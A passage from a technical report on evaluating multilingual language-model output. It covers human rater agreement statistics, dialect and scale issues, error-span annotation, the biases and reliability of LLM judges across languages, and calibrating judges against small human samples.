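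Suppose two Malay speakers compare models A and B on 100 prompts. The rows give the first rater's choices and the columns the second's.

| | A | B | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | 8 | 7 | 55 |
| **B** | 6 | 16 | 3 | 25 |
| **Tie** | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 52 | 28 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 + 16 + 10 = 66 prompts, so pₒ is 0.66. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.55 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.396. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or about 0.44.

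Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot when one model usually wins. Two people who each picked one model at random 77% of the time, Aya's win rate with its human annotators, would agree on roughly 62% to 65% of pairs, depending on how many of their other votes were ties. The Aya annotators agreed on 65% to 77%, so their kappa was between about 0 and 0.4. This is a rough estimate because Aya's win rate varied by language. This level of agreement doesn't undermine the overall result, since random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but a single annotator's verdict on a single pair was weak evidence.

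Kappa can mislead too. Suppose both raters prefer A on 85 prompts, both prefer B on 5, and they split on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is again 0.44. Evaluators should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same answer, and Dₑ is the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing scores, which is useful when each person rates only part of the data. It can also treat a 6 and a 7 as closer than a 2 and a 7, usually by squaring the difference between the scores.

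This invented example shows two raters' scores for five answers from a mix of weak and strong models and for five answers from strong models only.

| Answer | Mixed models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 7 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 7 and 6 |
| 4 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 |
| Observed disagreement, Dₒ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected disagreement, Dₑ | 5.36 | 0.64 |
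| Alpha | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The raters differ by one point on three answers in each column, so they are equally careful in both. Alpha falls from 0.89 to 0.07 because the strong models' answers are so similar that a one-point disagreement is as large as the real differences between them. A low alpha on strong models therefore doesn't prove that the raters were bad. Raters who reach a high alpha on a mixed set of models may still be unable to rank the strongest ones.

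### Close models and ties

The same thing happens with pairwise choices. Suppose each rater perceives the true difference in quality between two answers plus a random error, and calls a tie when the perceived difference is less than half the standard deviation of that error. The table shows the results for independent, normally distributed errors.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Ties | Chance that two raters agree |
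|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 87% |
| 1 | 24% | 54% |
| 0 | 38% | 34% |

With three options, raters who guessed would agree about a third of the time. As models get closer in quality, ties become common and the remaining votes become nearly random, even though the raters are just as good as before.

Between 27% and 43% of Chatbot Arena's votes from 2024 were ties, depending on the language. At these extremes, 1,000 votes include 730 that express a preference in one language but only 570 in the other, so the second language needs more votes to reach the same certainty.

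Models may tie more often in some languages because they are closer in ability there, but also because both write the language badly, the prompts are too easy to separate them, or voters use the tie button more freely. The Arena has separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers, and analysts who merge them lose information that would help tell these explanations apart.

### Proficient raters and dialects

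WMT25 had open-ended questions in 19 languages, but people rated answers in only ten. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the limits of their human evaluation to budget and the availability of annotators. In a separate summarisation task, the Turkish and Swedish ratings weren't ready when they submitted the paper.

Raters may need more than proficiency in the test language. The summarisation task used customer reviews in several languages, and no rater could be expected to read all those languages. The organisers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate the reviews into English, although raters could also see the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, 0.06 ahead of GPT 4.1. If the two Gemini models misread a review in the same way, a rater relying on the translation wouldn't notice. There is no evidence that this happened, but a translator from outside the test would have removed the doubt.

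Dialects make recruitment harder still. Egyptian Arabic produced the widest differences between models in the summarisation task, where TowerPlus 72B averaged 2.49 in Egyptian and 5.68 in the other eleven languages. In WMT25's translation task, models asked for Egyptian mostly wrote Standard Arabic, so the human ratings fell sharply, but the automatic metrics did not reflect the problem. Human raters can catch such errors only if they speak the right variety, and a Moroccan with excellent Standard Arabic may not be a good judge of Egyptian.

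Raters also need to know how to score an answer in the wrong variety of a language. Under the WMT25 rubric, two Egyptian raters could agree that a reply to an Egyptian prompt is in good Standard Arabic, yet one could give it a 1 for naturalness and the other a 7, depending on whether they count it as the wrong language. Test organisers can prevent this by deciding the rule in advance.

### Different uses of the scale

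The same score may mean different things in different countries. In the summarisation task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.42 in French and 5.44 in Japanese, but the average over all 17 models fell by almost as much, from 6.02 to 5.06. The models may write worse Japanese than French, or the Japanese raters may have been stricter, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

One remedy is to mix answers written by native speakers into the set without telling the raters. If the human answers in Japanese also average about 5.5, the raters are strict, whereas an average of 6.8 would mean the models' Japanese answers are worse. Only a few dozen human answers per language would be needed to detect a difference of that size.

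Averaging raw scores over languages also gives more influence to languages where scores vary more. The 17 models' scores ranged from 4.76 to 6.42 in French, a spread of 1.66 points, and from 1.57 to 5.57 in Egyptian Arabic, a spread of 4.00, so doing badly in Egyptian Arabic lowers a model's average far more than doing badly in French. TowerPlus 72B is 0.16 points behind Llama 4 Maverick in the overall average, but slightly ahead without Egyptian Arabic.

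Evaluators can correct for this by standardising the scores within each language:

z = (model's score − average score in the language) / standard deviation in the language

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score is then about 1.0 in French and 0.5 in Japanese. Standardising gives each language equal weight, but it discards any real difference in quality between languages. The wide spread in Egyptian Arabic probably reflects models writing in the wrong dialect, which a developer would want to know. It therefore makes sense to rank models by standardised scores and also publish the raw scores for each language.

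### Answers too long to rate

People rated answers to only 46 of the 100 open-ended questions at WMT25, partly because some questions led to overly long answers. Leaving those questions out was sensible, since a rater tired by a 1,500-word answer may give every later answer that day the same score. But they are also the hardest test of a model's ability to organise a text, so the coherence scores may be too high for models that become incoherent in long answers. The open-ended results also omit two model families, TowerPlus and EuroLLM, because their answers failed too often to be worth rating.

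The WMT25 summarisation task also limited how much raters had to read. The reviews to be summarised could total at most 1,500 characters per summary, and people rated only 18 summaries per model in each language. The organisers picked the ones where the models' outputs differed most, which makes each rating more informative but probably exaggerates how much models differ on a typical request. Even so, the ratings separated only Mistral 7B from the rest in nine of the twelve languages, and separated no models in Italian.

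For long-form answers, setting a word limit in the prompt is better than dropping the question afterwards. A 400-word limit gives every model the same space and is still long enough to test structure. Raters can also score paragraphs separately, but they then need to read the whole answer once to judge coherence.

### Marking errors instead of scoring impressions

Translation researchers have long had trouble getting raters to agree on overall scores, so some ask raters to mark errors. Kocmi and colleagues describe two such methods. In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), the rater highlights every error, labels it minor or major, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), the rater also assigns each error a category but gives no overall score. The passage loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

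Suppose a model writes this Malay answer about nasi lemak: *Anda bisa makan ia dengan sambal, iaitu kuah manis daripada kacang merah* ("You can eat it with sambal, which is a sweet sauce made from red beans").

| Marked words | Problem | Severity | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bisa* | Indonesian for "can"; in Malay it usually means "venom" | minor | −1 |
| *makan ia* | ungrammatical; should be *memakannya* | minor | −1 |
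| *kuah manis daripada kacang merah* | false, since sambal is a chilli paste | major | −5 |

The MQM score is −7. An ESA rater would mark the same words and might then give the sentence 40 out of 100. From the 40 alone, a developer can tell only that the sentence is poor. The marked words also show that it contains an Indonesian word, a grammatical mistake and a false fact, each of which needs a different fix.

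Much of this carries over to free writing. Errors in grammar, word choice, dialect and script appear in specific places whether or not the text is a translation. Marking them may also make it easier to judge naturalness, which Guo and colleagues' raters found hard to judge from single texts. But some unnatural writing can't be traced to one place. Joining two adjectives with "and" is grammatical in Chinese, and only its frequency shows that a model wrote the text, so a rater could read the whole answer without finding anything to mark.

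The content of free writing is harder to assess by highlighting errors. A rater can compare a translation with its source text and notice additions or omissions, but an open-ended answer has no source text. If an answer about Kelantan's shadow puppetry never mentions the state's restrictions on performances, the rater has no words to highlight. Poor order is also hard to highlight, because each paragraph may be fine on its own. Repetition is easier. If two suggestions in a brainstorming answer both amount to using less coconut milk, the rater can mark the second.

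Length also distorts error totals. A 100-word answer with three minor errors scores −3 and a 400-word answer with eight scores −8, although the longer answer has fewer errors per 100 words (2 against 3). This matters little for translations of the same passage, which have similar lengths. For free writing, evaluators should divide the total by the number of words, because otherwise a model could improve its score by writing less.

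A native speaker can reasonably evaluate a long-form answer by marking language errors, checking the content against a rubric of expected points, and scoring the coherence of the whole text. This takes longer than giving one score each for language, content and coherence, so it suits a few dozen answers per language better than thousands.

Translation researchers are also trying to combine error marking with direct comparison. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has people evaluate several translations at once. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in that year's main translation task and that a new contrastive protocol was in preparation. Seeing the answers together could help raters tell close models apart, as in a pairwise protocol, while the marked errors would still show how good each one is. With open-ended answers, though, raters would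 have to keep several different texts in mind instead of several versions of one, so the method would probably work best with two or three short answers at a time.

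## Language models as judges in many languages

An LLM judge can score in minutes a set of answers that would take a native speaker days, so evaluators now use LLM judges for most open-ended text. How well a judge's scores can replace a native speaker's depends on the judge, the language and how close the compared models are in quality.

### A judging call, step by step

In a judging call, a program writes an ordinary request to a language model and reads the reply. Suppose two models have each answered *Cadangkan lima cara untuk menjadikan nasi lemak lebih sihat* ("Suggest five ways to make nasi lemak healthier").

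1. The program fills in a template. The template of Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gives the model its role, names the language of the answers, lists the criteria, fixes the output format, and ends with the question and the answer. Everything is in English except the question and answer. A pairwise template includes both answers, labelled A and B.
2. The criteria may ask for one overall verdict or for one score at a time. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues gave the judges the human raters' rubric and made a separate call for instruction following, naturalness and coherence, so scoring 7,360 answers took about 22,000 calls per judge.
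3. The judge writes a short explanation and then its verdict. The order matters because a model writes one token after another. An explanation that comes first can influence the verdict, while one that comes afterwards can only justify it.
4. The program extracts the verdict. In the format of Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, the judge writes its feedback, then the word RESULT in brackets, then an integer from 1 to 5, and the program looks for the integer.
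5. For a pair, the program repeats the call with the two answers in the opposite order.
6. Some evaluators also repeat identical calls, because a judge that samples its words at random may change its mind. In one of the set-ups of Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, the judge scores each answer three times. The most common score counts, or the average if all three differ.

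Parsing the judge's replies can distort results without anyone noticing. Mehrabi and colleagues excluded replies without a valid score from their averages. This is harmless if failures are random, but a judge probably fails most often on garbled answers, and excluding those raises the average of the model that wrote them. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of failures per model and language. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, used software that restricts the judge's output to the required format. This guarantees a readable score, but the score may still not be sensible.

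To illustrate the swap in step 5, suppose the judge reads 100 pairs of answers from A and B and always has to pick a winner. It picks A 62 times when A's answer comes first and 48 times when B's does. A's win-rate difference is 0.24 in the first order and −0.04 in the second, and the fair estimate is their average, 0.10. Always putting A first would have more than doubled A's lead. The tester can also count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and call every other pair a tie. If A wins both times on 42 pairs and B on 32, A's lead is again 0.10, and the verdicts on the remaining 26 pairs depended on the order alone.

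### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Kreutzer and colleagues tested for it outside English by comparing Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on mArenaHard, a set of translated chatbot prompts. The win rates shifted clearly when they reversed the order of the answers, reworded the judge's instructions, or replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes only the first of these effects.

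*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. It may partly explain why GPT-4 preferred Aya to the much terser mT0 ten percentage points more often than human annotators did.

Fu and Liu's template includes an instruction to ignore length, but setting a word limit in the original request is safer because the judge then sees answers of similar length. For existing answers, Fu and Liu point to a correction by Dubois and colleagues (2024), which uses regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had been equal. However, if a model writes longer answers because it includes more useful ideas, the correction also removes some of the credit for those ideas.

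*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or that of closely related models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of published research on multilingual and low-resource settings, argues that this bias matters most in languages that few models cover. If only three model families write passable Yoruba, the judge will probably belong to one of them. All 13 judges at WMT25 had also written answers for the test. The best-known measurements of self-preference are in English, so there is no standard correction for Yoruba. The practical solution is to exclude models from the judge's own family or to use a second judge from a different one.

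Judges that score single answers can also be too generous. According to the survey, Hada and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages and found that it tended to give higher scores when humans disagreed with each other, most of all in lower-resource languages and those without a Latin script. In a more extreme example from WMT25's summarisation task, GPT 4.1 gave the perfect score of 7 on every criterion to almost all the summaries of between four and nine models. When two models get 7 on nearly everything, their order depends on the few summaries that scored lower, so the judge's ranking of the strongest models is close to arbitrary.

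### The same answer in different languages

A reliable judge should give the same verdict on an answer and its faithful translation. Fu and Liu tested five judges on parallel data for question answering, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, covering a total of 25 languages. The answers were the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would approve all of them in every language. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater.

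Fu and Liu summarise the result as an average kappa of about 0.3, but the scores in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on yes-or-no verdicts.

These very low kappas are hard to interpret because the right verdict is always "correct". That makes chance agreement very high, so a handful of odd verdicts can pull kappa close to zero. The last column shows how often the judge gave the same verdict in two languages, as implied by its accuracy and kappa.

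| Judge and task | Answers approved | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa of the three, although its verdict almost never depended on the language. Llama has nearly the same kappa but gave the same verdict across languages only a little more than half the time. A mean kappa of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that judges contradict themselves on most answers. Still, GPT-4o changed its verdict between languages on about one summary in five, which is a fault.

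The test also can't detect a judge that approves everything, because it contains only correct answers. Such a judge would be perfectly accurate and consistent on the test but useless for comparing models. Fu and Liu chose reference answers because they needed texts that match across languages, and matching wrong answers are hard to find.

The judges' consistency varied across languages and tasks. On question answering, verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with those in English at a kappa of 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002. Larger models and specifically multilingual ones were not reliably more consistent. With a general rubric, asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32. A more detailed rubric lowered the kappa, perhaps because the model had already learned the task.

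Mehrabi and colleagues extended this kind of test to 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages, and to nine ways of writing the judge's prompt. Their four open-weight judges produced more than a million scores, mostly for reference texts. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompting method only 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, because a method that raised one judge's scores often lowered another's. Much of the remaining variation comes from the texts themselves. Because judges score differently, an average of 4.2 for one model from one judge and 3.8 for another model from a different judge doesn't show which model writes better, even if both judges used the same rubric.

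Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, compared rankings of models instead of single verdicts. They generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings, and used a small set of annotations by native Estonian speakers as a reference. Surface measures such as vocabulary variety ranked the models similarly in the three languages. When models were ranked by the judge's scores for coherence and instruction following, some rankings reversed from one language to the next, and the correlations were near zero.

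They attribute the changes in ranking to unstable judging, since the generation settings were the same in all three languages. But even with identical settings, a model may write more coherent Finnish than Hungarian, in which case the ranking ought to change. Complete reversals are less plausible as real differences in quality because the three languages are related and have similar resources, so the judge is probably responsible for much of the instability.

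### Agreement with people

A judge's consistency across languages is useful only if the judge is also right, which for open-ended writing means agreeing with people who read the language. Kreutzer and colleagues had four models judge 200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in each of 18 languages. Agreement with the human voters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.28 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Command A, 0.25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.20 for Aya Expanse 32B.

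The highest achievable score on this measure is far below 1, because each pair has only one vote, from an anonymous visitor, and another visitor might well have voted differently. Ties have also become more common as models have improved, rising from 29% of votes in 2023 to 40% in 2024 across the six most common languages. Without a second vote on each pair, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.28 and 1 comes from errors by the judge.

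GPT-4o and Command A were each the best judge in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five, and Aya Expanse 32B in one. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the best judge depends on the language. That may be true, but an alpha based on 200 pairs can easily be off by 0.1, and three equally good judges would each come first in about six of 18 languages by chance. The result is a better reason to check a judge in each language than to choose a particular judge for any one language.

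WMT25 has the most detailed comparison, because people and judges scored the same answers with the same rubric. Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement at two levels. At the system level, they computed how often the judge and people ranked a pair of models in the same order by average score. At the item level, they computed how often the judge and the human rater agreed on which of two models' answers to a prompt was better, or that the two were equal.

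| Judge | Open-ended, models | Open-ended, single answers | Naturalness, single answers | Summaries, models | Summaries, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
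| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The best language-model judges rank models almost as people do, but they disagree with people on more than 40% of comparisons between individual answers. They do worst on naturalness, the criterion on which human raters found the largest differences between models. Small models are poor at both ranking models and comparing individual answers, and Mistral 7B's ranking of models on open-ended answers is barely better than chance.

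The system-level and item-level figures aren't on the same scale, because guessing gets about half of the system-level pairs right but only about a third of the item-level ones, which have three possible outcomes. Many system-level pairs are also easy. The 16 models make 120 pairs, and in 85 of them the human averages differ by more than 0.13 points, roughly the margin of error. If the system-level figure describes the overall ranking, a judge that got those 85 pairs right and guessed the other 35 would reach about 0.85. The best judges reached 0.95, but much of that comes from telling large models from small ones.

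### How errors average out

The rest of the difference between 0.95 and 0.57 is a matter of averaging. Suppose each of model A's answers is 0.3 points better than B's on the seven-point scale. The judge's score for any answer is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The error on the difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. On a single prompt, the judge puts A ahead with probability

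Φ(0.3 / 1.41) = 0.58

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the judge scores n prompts and averages, the standard deviation of the error shrinks to 1.41/√n, and the same calculation gives the middle column of this table. In the last column, the judge also favours B by 0.4 points on every prompt, perhaps because B writes longer answers or is a version of the judge itself.

| Prompts | Chance that the judge ranks A first, random errors only | The same, with a bias of 0.4 towards B |
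|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47% |
| 46 (one language at WMT25) | 93% | 32% |
| 460 (ten languages) | over 99.9% | 6% |

If a judge's errors are random, it will almost always pick the better of two models over the whole test set, even if it is barely better than chance on a single prompt. But if it is biased toward the worse model by more than the true difference between the two, adding prompts makes it more likely to pick the wrong one. The high system-level figures at WMT25 suggest that bias was usually smaller than the differences between models. However, competing models often differ by less than 0.1 points, and a bias of that size could reverse their order without lowering the system-level figure much.

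Kocmi and colleagues are more worried about this in the summarisation task. The best judges still ordered 91% of model pairs correctly, but they agreed with people on only about half of the individual comparisons, and GPT 4.1 also gave scores that were too high. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges may be responding to properties of the text that correlate with quality, instead of to faithfulness or coverage. For example, a judge that rewarded polished grammar would rank large models above small ones without checking any claims against the reviews, but this would stop working once all the models wrote polished text.

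An LLM judge is suitable for ranking models of clearly different strength over hundreds of prompts, but not for finding a model's worst answers or deciding whether a particular answer in Hindi is good enough to show to a user.

### How researchers check their judges

Many researchers trust their judges without this kind of evidence. The 2026 survey searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, as of November 2025. It found 650 papers about LLM judges, of which only 49 also mentioned several languages or low-resource ones. After reading those 49, the researchers kept 33 in which a model actually evaluates text. The true number is certainly larger, because this search misses papers that mention their judge only in the methods section.

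Of the 33 papers, 15 used judges from a single model family, and ten of these used only OpenAI's GPT models. Eight papers never compared the judge's scores with human judgments or reference labels, and three of those eight evaluated text in low-resource languages. One of these three used GPT-4o to score Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage.

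Of the other 25, 23 compared the judge with people or reference labels, but some did so in only one of the languages where they used it. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the judge was least likely to fail.

The survey also cites evidence that the missing checks matter. Watts and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with people on Indian languages and found that agreement dropped when the judge had to score single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and when answers involved culturally specific details. But Zubiaga and colleagues also cite Jeong and colleagues (2025), who found that pairwise judging amplifies biases such as the preference for long or authoritative-sounding answers.

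### Training a judge for many languages

One remedy is to fine-tune a model for judging. Pombal and colleagues built M-Prometheus from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each training example contains an instruction, one or two answers, a rubric, written feedback and a verdict. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new examples directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, keeping the feedback and rubrics in English. Each language has 10,000 examples with one answer and 10,000 with two. They call this data "natively multilingual" because it wasn't translated, though it was written by a model rather than by native speakers.

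To test whether this was better than translating English examples, they trained 7-billion-parameter judges on different data mixtures. MM-Eval contains mostly native text in up to 18 languages, and M-RewardBench contains translated text in 23. In both tests, the judge picks the better of two answers. For the last column, the judge chose the best of 30 answers written by a small model in French, Chinese and Hindi. A separate LLM judge then estimated how often the chosen answer would beat the small model's ordinary one.

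| Training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Win rate of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.6% | 78.2% | 61.4% |
| plus translated examples, 3 languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| plus native examples, 3 languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| plus native examples, 5 languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| plus examples of judging translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 59.7% |

Judges trained on native examples beat those trained on translated ones on MM-Eval and at choosing answers, but not on M-RewardBench. M-RewardBench is a translated test, so it may favour judges that have seen translated text. The advantage of native examples over English-only training on MM-Eval is tiny with three languages and under two points with five. Examples of judging translations raised MM-Eval scores more, mostly because they helped the judge detect answers that mix languages. The base model mattered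 more than any of these differences in training data. Replacing Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 7B under the same English training raised the MM-Eval score by ten points and the M-RewardBench score by nearly 14.

The final 14-billion-weight M-Prometheus scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, against 71.9% for GPT-4o and 68.2% for the untrained Qwen model. On M-RewardBench it scored 79.5%, below GPT-4o (85.8%) and the untrained model (80.8%). Training therefore made the judge better at some tasks, especially spotting mixed languages, and slightly worse at others.

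### Small trained judges and large untrained ones

Zubiaga and colleagues asked when training a judge is worth the effort. They tested Llama models and Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, as judges in English, Spanish and Basque on two sets of scored answers. For RECON, GPT-4o wrote answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, the same way the training data was made. For FLASK, people scored real model answers. The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores.

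| Judge | RECON, English | RECON, Basque | FLASK, English | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untrained as a judge | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, untrained as a judge | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, untrained as a judge | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

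On RECON, the small trained judge matched GPT-5.2 in English and slightly beat it in Basque, but it fell far behind on FLASK. Training made the larger Latxa model worse on FLASK, as its scores drifted towards 5 with each pass over the training data. M-Prometheus shows the same collapse. The paper's tables disagree about how well the 8-billion-parameter model judged Basque before training, so the size of its gain on RECON is uncertain.

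RECON overstates how good trained judges are because it rewards them for guessing the grade GPT-4o intended. FLASK is a better guide to real use, but its human scores are for English answers, which Zubiaga and colleagues then machine-translated into Basque. A judge that marked down clumsy Basque would therefore lose points, even though a Basque reader would agree with it. FLASK measures whether a judge can follow the content in Basque but not whether it can tell good Basque from bad.

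A team that has human-scored answers of exactly the kind it wants to judge can save money by training a small model. Other teams are better off using the strongest available model without further training. For training, Zubiaga and colleagues found that starting from a model already adapted to the language works better than translating the training data. Their Basque-adapted 8B model trained on English examples scored 0.76 on Basque RECON, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary Llama trained on Basque translations.

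### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel some of them. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, are right 78% of the time as a panel. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge. A panel can also be worse than its best judge. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, again with independent errors, the panel is right only 79% of the time because the two weak judges often outvote the strong one.

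Fu and Liu tested how consistent a panel of three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B) was across languages. The panel was usually more consistent than its least consistent member, but it beat its most consistent member in only two of ten comparisons, both with yes-or-no verdicts. A panel therefore helps a team that doesn't know which judge is least consistent, but a team that has checked its judges can use the most consistent one.

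The judges on a panel also have to differ. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, the average scores of two Qwen judges under different prompts had a correlation of 0.82, while Gemma's correlation with each of the other three judges was near zero or negative. On a panel of two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge, the Qwen judges would in effect decide the result.

A team with one judge can instead have it judge the same answer in several languages and take a vote. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested this on multiple-choice questions recast as yes-or-no judgments, half about a right answer and half about a wrong one. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, translated each item itself. Voting raised its accuracy by about one percentage point on four of the six tests. On the other two, accuracy fell to chance level, from 58.6% to 49.0% on XCOPA and from 67.0% to 50.4% on Wino-X, a test of pronouns.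 A likely reason is that so small a model translated the items poorly.

Fu and Lu instead feed disagreement between languages back to the judge. The judge gives verdicts and explanations in four languages. If the verdicts aren't unanimous, it reads all four responses and judges again, for up to three rounds. Accuracy on XCOPA rose to 63.4% for Qwen, from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1, and from 85.5% to 88.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Part of the gain comes from reconsidering the answer, because having Qwen reconsider in one language already raised its accuracy to 60.7%. XCOPA questions have one right answer, and the method is untested on judgments such as how natural a Malay essay sounds. Judging that essay through translations would remove the naturalness the judge should assess.

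### English or the language of the answer

An evaluator can put three things into English, and the evidence differs for each. The first is the judge's instructions and rubric. Fu and Liu kept theirs in English because earlier work had found this worked better. Zubiaga and colleagues tested the choice directly. On RECON, judges trained with English rubrics and Basque or Spanish answers reached a correlation of 0.73, against 0.56 for judges trained with everything translated. On FLASK, the language of the rubric made little difference.

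Mehrabi and colleagues found that the effect of translating a judge's instructions into the language of the answer depends on the judge. Translation raised Gemma 3 27B's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. The largest drop in any single language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. The texts were mostly good references, so higher scores were usually more accurate. However, Gemma's scores with the plain English prompt were unusually low, only 2.29 on question answering, and they recovered under other prompts too, so translation may have helped Gemma only because its starting point was so poor. English instructions are a reasonable default, and testing translated ones on a few dozen answers takes an afternoon.

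The second option is to translate the answer into English before judging it. This helps a judge that reads the language poorly, but it hides errors in the original wording. If a Malay answer uses the Indonesian word *bisa* for "can", the error disappears in the English translation. The method is defensible for checking facts and coverage, but not for judging naturalness, dialect or formality.

The third option uses no judge. In *Cross-lingual Evaluation of Multilingual Text Generation*, Chollampatt, Pham and colleagues (2025) translated non-English inputs into English and had a strong model write English reference answers. They used a cross-lingual metric to compare the tested model's non-English output with those references. For news summaries in four languages, their scores correlated highly with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human references. They applied the method to over 90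 languages. It suits summaries, where good answers resemble one another, but for brainstorming it would penalise any good idea missing from the reference.

### Checking the judge against a few people

Chung and Freienthal recommend calibrating a judge against a small human sample in each language, and the survey gives similar advice. Neither tests how much a small sample achieves, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 Malay prompts and finds a win-rate difference of 0.12 in A's favour. On 200 of these prompts, Malay speakers also choose a winner. There the judge's difference is 0.15 and the people's is 0.05, so the judge favours A by 0.10 too much. The corrected estimate is

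0.12 + (0.05 − 0.15) = 0.02

and A's lead has nearly disappeared.

The correction is itself uncertain. If we treat GPT-4o's alpha of 0.28 in the arena comparison as the correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts, and assume that 35% of pairs are ties, an estimate of the judge's bias from 200 pairs has a margin of error of about ±0.13. That is precise enough to detect a bias of 0.4, like the one that ruined the ranking in the worked example, but not to confirm the estimated bias of 0.10.

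With a judge this weak, the corrected estimate is even noisier than the one from the 200 human verdicts alone. Evaluators can fix this by giving the judge less weight the less it agrees with people. With the best weight and plenty of extra prompts, the combined estimate is as precise as one from

n / (1 − r²)

human verdicts, where n is the number of real ones and r is the correlation. At r = 0.28, the judge makes 200 human verdicts worth 217. At r = 0.7, it makes them worth 392. So a judge that agrees weakly with people saves almost no human work when two models are close, however many prompts it scores, unless the evaluators simply assume that it has no bias.

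The same 200 verdicts also measure r, the figure evaluators need most but seldom publish for each language. If r is high for a language, the judge can supply most of the verdicts, but if it is low, as seems likely for Odia or Yoruba, the money is better spent on more human verdicts than on more calls to the judge.

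## From single judgments to a comparison of models

After people or an LLM have judged the outputs, evaluators have to work out whether one model writes better than the other or was favored only because of the prompts chosen.

### The error on a win-rate difference

If model A wins a share w of the n prompts and loses a share l, the win-rate difference is d = w − l, and its standard error is

SE = √[(w + l − d²) / n]

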